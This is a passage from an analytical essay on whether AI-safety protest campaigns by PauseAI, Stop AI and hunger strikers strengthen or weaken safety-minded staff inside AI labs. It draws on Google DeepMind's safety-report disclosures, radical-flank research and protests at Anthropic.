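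Both Harrison and Social Change Lab cite Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage. After the project became public in March 2018, about 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. This is good evidence that staff can change a company's decision. But they did it by confronting management openly and in large numbers, which is very different from acting as the reasonable person whom managers turn to when others protest. A single researcher is also much easier to punish than 3,000 employees. The Waging Nonviolence essay says that Google retaliated against Timnit Gebru, a former researcher there who exposed biases in AI systems.

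### PauseAI and Google DeepMind

In 2025 PauseAI ran a campaign with the kind of modest demand that had worked for animal advocates. Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. These were voluntary promises to assess the risks of advanced models before deploying them and to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments took part in the testing.

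Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. A product manager said this was because the release was "experimental", although Google had already offered the model to all its free users. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) criticised the omission on 9 April. A week later Google published a short model card, a document describing how a company built and tested a model, and on 28 April it added details of its safety tests and mentioned unnamed external testers. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* complains that Google would not tell reporters whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had been involved. This is the strongest part of PauseAI's case, because the words "if at all" in Google's promise allowed it to answer that no government had tested the model, but not to refuse to answer.

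PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) acknowledges that the group ultimately wants a moratorium, but says that for now it was asking Google only to keep its existing promises. It made three demands:

1. Define "deployment" to include any release that the public can use.
2. Publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models.
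3. Name the governments and independent groups that test each model, and say exactly when they do so.

Volunteers then emailed their MPs, and on 29 August PauseAI's British branch published the demands as an open letter signed by 60 parliamentarians. The list in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) has since grown to 63 and includes the former defence secretary Lord Browne, the Bishop of Oxford, the Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne, several Green MPs, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. These are the sort of political allies Harrison thought AI protesters lacked, though they signed a call for transparency rather than a pause.

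In a statement reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), Google DeepMind denied breaking its word, saying that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK institute. But the company also told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it, and it named three outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google had previously failed to answer reporters' questions about government testing. It answered in response to an article about the letter, so this disclosure is the concession the campaign can most plausibly claim.

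Google did better with its next major model. On 18 November 2025, the day it released Gemini 3, Hassabis and colleagues named the same three testers and said that the UK institute had received early access. The launch post also linked to a model card, although Google again called the release a preview. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), from the same month, summarises the external testing, but its sections on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks refer only to "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell who did which test. The launch post gave no testing dates and no timetable for future reports. PauseAI therefore got part of its third demand and, for this model at least, much of what the other two were meant to achieve.

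It is hard to say how much of this PauseAI caused. Google published its April documents after criticism in the press but before the protest. European Union rules for the most powerful AI models began to apply in August 2025, which gave Google another reason to document its testing. In December, Isaac and Larter (2025) announced a broader research agreement in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* and said the institute had tested Google's most capable models since 2023. Neither that announcement nor the Gemini 3 launch post mentions the campaign.

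The improvement may not have lasted either. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google ran its safety framework tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, but published only a quick summary of the results. If the protest had given DeepMind's safety-minded staff lasting authority over what the company discloses, the fuller reports would probably have continued. But the staff may instead have seen little new to report, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing who decided to publish only a summary.

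## How PauseAI, its critics and lab staff use the evidence

PauseAI's supporters and critics both cite the radical flank effect, but mostly when discussing politicians, voters and outside organisations. They mention safety-minded lab staff less often, and usually as people a protest might offend.

### The case for pressure

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, argued in 2023 that AI safety needed people pressuring institutions from outside (an "outside game") as well as people trying to change them from within (an "inside game"). She modeled this on animal advocacy, where the Humane League could attack the meat producer Tyson Foods on social media while the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat, welcomed Tyson's investment in a startup. In her experience, radical vegans made it easier for milder advocates to get a hearing.

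Elmore expected the same to happen in AI. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that was then testing models for dangerous abilities, had to worry that companies would cut off its access. She suggested that with enough public pressure, companies might beg it to test their models. Baron and colleagues found a similar benefit for a cooperative activist, and in both cases the benefit would go to an outside group rather than to staff.

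Elmore was also suspicious of attempts to make AI safer from inside AI companies. She thought people who relied on these companies for a salary might adopt their outlook, and that the public would be confused to see someone helping to build a technology they called dangerous. So she wasn't promising that protests would strengthen safety teams.

A PauseAI volunteer who gave up a career in machine learning makes a more modest claim. He says that a radical flank prepares an audience for moderate persuasion, but that he protests simply to say what he believes. The flank effect makes him worry less about the harm he might do if he is wrong. He also mentions a drawback, that he has struggled to have real two-way conversations with people at the leading labs. This is one person's experience, but it concerns contact with lab staff, which the opinion surveys didn't measure.

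### PauseAI's own strategy

PauseAI's leaders don't describe it as a radical flank. In the 2026 strategy post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, borrow four roles from the American activist Bill Moyer. The post doesn't cover PauseAI US.

| Role | What it does | Examples in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
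| Citizen | Understands the problem and makes concern about it normal | Science communicators, prominent experts, researchers who quit labs over safety |
| Change Agent | Organises citizens into a lasting political force | PauseAI |
| Reformer | Briefs politicians and drafts policy | ControlAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) |
| Rebel | Forces the issue onto the agenda through defiance | Groups that build on general anti-AI feeling |

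They expect readers to take PauseAI for a Rebel because it holds protests, but they say the protests are meant to show politicians how many people care and how seriously. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. PauseAI wants to provide that support and eventually win an international treaty.

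The plan therefore depends much less on persuading companies than the DeepMind campaign might suggest. Da Rui and Fournes agree that one company pausing alone is not a long-term solution, and they want a treaty partly because they don't expect the most reckless companies to stop voluntarily. If they are right, a protest that annoys executives could still be worthwhile.

Safety-minded staff have no obvious place in this scheme. Researchers who walk out of a lab count as Citizens, while the Reformers are policy organisations. The post's list of ways the movement could fail includes drifting from its mission and becoming associated with violence, but not weakening allies inside the labs.

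One of the post's arguments could still apply to staff. Da Rui and Fournes say people keep unusual worries to themselves because being wrong alone is more embarrassing than being wrong in company. A visible movement makes such worries seem less odd. An engineer might then find it easier to question a release date, unless her managers have come to associate such questions with outside activists. The post is also a fundraising appeal, written when PauseAI expected its funds to run out in October 2026, so its account of the group's promise deserves some caution.

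### What the tactics finding predicts

In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, moderate groups gained a little from radical tactics but hardly at all from a radical agenda. PauseAI combines an ambitious demand with lawful demonstrations, so on this evidence it should have little effect on moderate groups.

The public may not see PauseAI's demand for a pause as radical. In YouGov polls in 2023, 58 to 61 percent of American adults supported a pause on AI research, as did 51 percent when the research group Rethink Priorities repeated the poll. An executive who is trying to train the next model before a rival does will see a pause very differently, so PauseAI may still look radical to the people whom safety-minded staff need to persuade.

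Stop AI fits the experiments better because its members break the law. But blocking a door is much milder than throwing stones at employees' cars, and the German experiment, in which protesters blocked a street, found no gain for moderates. If Stop AI helps anyone, it will probably help an outside group that people can compare it with, such as PauseAI or ControlAI, rather than safety staff.

### Whether people can tell the groups apart

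In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht accepts that activists can help moderates, but only if people see the two as clearly distinct. He thinks AI safety is unlikely to meet this condition. Few people know the field well enough to tell its factions apart, and the movement and the policy organisations probably share funders. He says senior American officials already watch where AI safety money goes and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the major funders. An overzealous protest could then discredit a careful policy organisation that had nothing to do with it.

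Leicht also worries that advocacy groups could make existing public support look manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, which he attributes partly to politicians believing that the opposition was genuine. He thinks the opposition would have carried less weight if the ban's supporters could have shown that an advocacy group had organised it. He would rather see narrow groups campaign on their own issues, such as artists on copyright.

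The Austrian experiment supports Leicht's condition, since moderates there gained only when they distanced themselves from the radicals. Shared funding is probably a minor problem with the public, because hardly anyone checks who pays for a campaign, but officials and executives might well check. However, AI executives know the field much better than voters do, and some came from it, so they can probably tell a colleague from a protester. They may still find it convenient to conflate the two.

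In practice the groups do mix. Trazzi (2026) announced in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* that about 140 people would march on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco that March. They wanted each chief executive to say whether their company would stop developing new frontier models if every other major lab credibly did the same. The coalition included MIRI's Nate Soares, a Berkeley professor and representatives of PauseAI. Guido Reichstadter, who co-founded Stop AI and practises civil disobedience, also took part, according to Futurism. Lab staff watching the march would have seen him alongside researchers and lawful campaigners.

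Da Rui and Fournes respond to the worry about drift by noting that PauseAI's chapters must follow a charter and that the central organisation can withdraw their right to use its name. These rules may stop PauseAI's own chapters from drifting, but they can't control who joins a march organised by another group. On existing public support, Da Rui and Fournes reply that private concern puts hardly any pressure on politicians until someone organises it. Leicht would answer that politicians care about an organised group mainly as a sign of what other voters think, and that a group built to pressure them is a poor sign of this.

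A writer on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, goes further and objects to AI safety looking like activism at all. The writer shares PauseAI's goal and accepts that its members don't block roads or damage paintings. But the writer thinks PauseAI's slogans and crowds outside offices remind people of activists who use those tactics, and expects this to repel more people than it attracts. This claim about assimilation has no data behind it, and one commenter found the argument too shallow to change anyone's mind. The French experiment gives some reason to doubt the claim, because respondents didn't treat all activism alike. Engineers may be less forgiving than the French public, though, and their opinion matters more to a colleague on the safety team.

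### Working as a moderate

People also cite Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, in this dispute, although his argument is about how advocacy affects the advocate's own beliefs. *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate* uses "radicals" for people who want burdensome restrictions on AI, such as PauseAI, and "moderates" for people who, like Shlegeris, look for safety measures that companies could easily adopt. He thinks moderate work keeps a person's beliefs more accurate, because moderates have to persuade staff at AI companies, who know the subject and will notice a bad argument, while activists have to get the attention of people who know little about it.

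Shlegeris says this is not a strong reason to think the moderates' overall strategy is right, and he calls radical activism "very promising". He also doesn't claim that protests hurt moderates. He works outside the companies and thinks working inside them poses its own substantial risks to a person's judgement.

Some replies to his post question the value of an informed audience. One commenter compares moderates to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. The commenter argues that cheap technical measures are easier to reason about than a change in how the world governs AI, but may not be enough. Another points out that spending time with company staff can distort your judgement too, because it is hard to believe your friends are doing harm.

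One reply argues that big changes within companies depend more on coalitions than on technical detail. If so, a safety researcher who wants to delay a release needs allies and bargaining power more than a better paper. Outside pressure might provide some of that power. For smaller changes, friendly persuasion seems to work. When someone asked what it had achieved, the answer was that AI companies were researching "AI control" (ways to stop a model from doing damage even if nobody can trust it) and planned to some extent to adopt it.

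### Threats and violence

The November 2025 threats that led OpenAI to lock down its offices show how a radical flank could hurt staff directly. Safety researchers were among the people the company had to protect. Staff would probably have found it harder that week to tell a manager that the protesters had a point, but this is a guess about how managers react. The lockdown isn't evidence that OpenAI took its safety team less seriously afterwards.

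The protest groups condemned the April 2026 attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. PauseAI's strategy calls for this response. Da Rui and Fournes say the group will publicly dissociate itself from anyone who advocates violence, because being linked to violence would be catastrophic for the movement if it didn't act quickly. Such statements may help a moderate group with the public, but they do less for employees, who have no press office and would find it awkward to tell their managers that they oppose violence.

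### The protest at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a harder case for both sides because it presents itself as the most safety-conscious of the leading labs. On 19 November 2026, the day it first sold shares to the public, about a hundred people protested outside its San Francisco offices, according to Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026). They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human help.

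The protesters were partly addressing the staff. In *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, Raemon (2026) urged employees to spend their time arguing with the company's leaders or asking politicians for laws that would stop it. He suspected that many employees resented safety advocates for ignoring how hard they worked on the problem.

Tadepalli (2026) complains in *The pro-Anthropic protest* that the event was far too friendly. One sign read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier", and others had jokes only insiders would understand. A speaker shouted "shut it down!" and then took the microphone back to explain that he meant only recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli says a reporter would have seen a family squabble rather than an emergency.

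He concludes that safety-minded staff would understand a harsher protest and not be alienated by it. In 2022 he helped organise a strike by graduate students at the University of California. Many students worried about upsetting their supervisors, but the professors he spoke to accepted that the dispute wasn't personal. The comparison is encouraging but not very close, because a ban on recursive self-improvement could end some Anthropic employees' projects, while a pay rise for students doesn't threaten a professor's research.

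Tadepalli also quotes an essay by Jasmine Sun in The New York Times, which has the most direct evidence about influence inside a lab. Sun reports that some worried employees had asked whether Anthropic should stop training better models even if its competitors carried on. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea and "urged staff members to stop listening to outside activists".

This looks like assimilation, with a manager treating an employee's question as the activists' question. It could also mean that activists had gotten staff to raise the matter. Either way, the employees weren't acting as a moderate flank, because stopping alone is more drastic than the coordinated halt the March protesters had asked about. A request for three more weeks of testing might have been better received. Sun's essay appeared the day before the November protest, so Amodei can't have been reacting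 to that protest.

### Hunger strikes

Four days after the protest, Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. Davis's *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that his demands included that Anthropic stop training AI and put at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. But TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he listed eight conditions and would end the strike if any one was met.

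Callender also made a far more modest demand, that Anthropic warn its users that AI might kill everyone. This would take little effort and be easy to check, like the demands that worked for animal advocates. Anthropic had already warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its share sale. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Callender was nevertheless still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day.

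In an earlier strike, in 2025, Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic for 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes, while others fasted outside Google DeepMind. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) says the strikes attracted press coverage but no response from either company. A defender of the strike quoted in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* conceded that Anthropic was more safety-conscious than OpenAI, but thought OpenAI would have removed the strikers sooner because Stop AI had already caused trouble there. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic objected that such a protest mostly reaches people who already agree, while another commenter thought people were too quick to call hunger strikes useless.

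The radical flank experiments don't settle how lab employees react to a hunger strike, because the radicals in those experiments harmed or inconvenienced other people. Hunger strikers harm themselves, which might make an employee walking past feel guilty rather than threatened.

### What lab staff have said

Former employees have been the most outspoken. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years, and 100 million people saw his posts warning about the technology, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He then spoke at the November protest, but after leaving he could no longer argue with Anthropic's managers as a colleague.

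In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Adler was criticising the company, not assessing whether protests help. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, but it now has more than 5,000 employees. Growth could therefore have reduced the influence of safety-minded staff even without any protests.

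Current staff are much harder to hear from. Callender said that the Anthropic employees he met during his hunger strike were sympathetic, according to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), a second-hand report in Ukrainian. People are often polite to a hunger striker, so this is weak evidence of what those employees would tell their managers. At an earlier protest over military AI, the reporter for Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* watched people who were probably OpenAI employees walk past "studiously avoiding eye contact". They may have disagreed with the protesters, or agreed but not wanted a colleague to notice.

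None of these accounts comes from a systematic survey of lab staff, so they can't show how common each reaction is. They also over-represent people who have resigned, because those people can criticise a company without risking their jobs.
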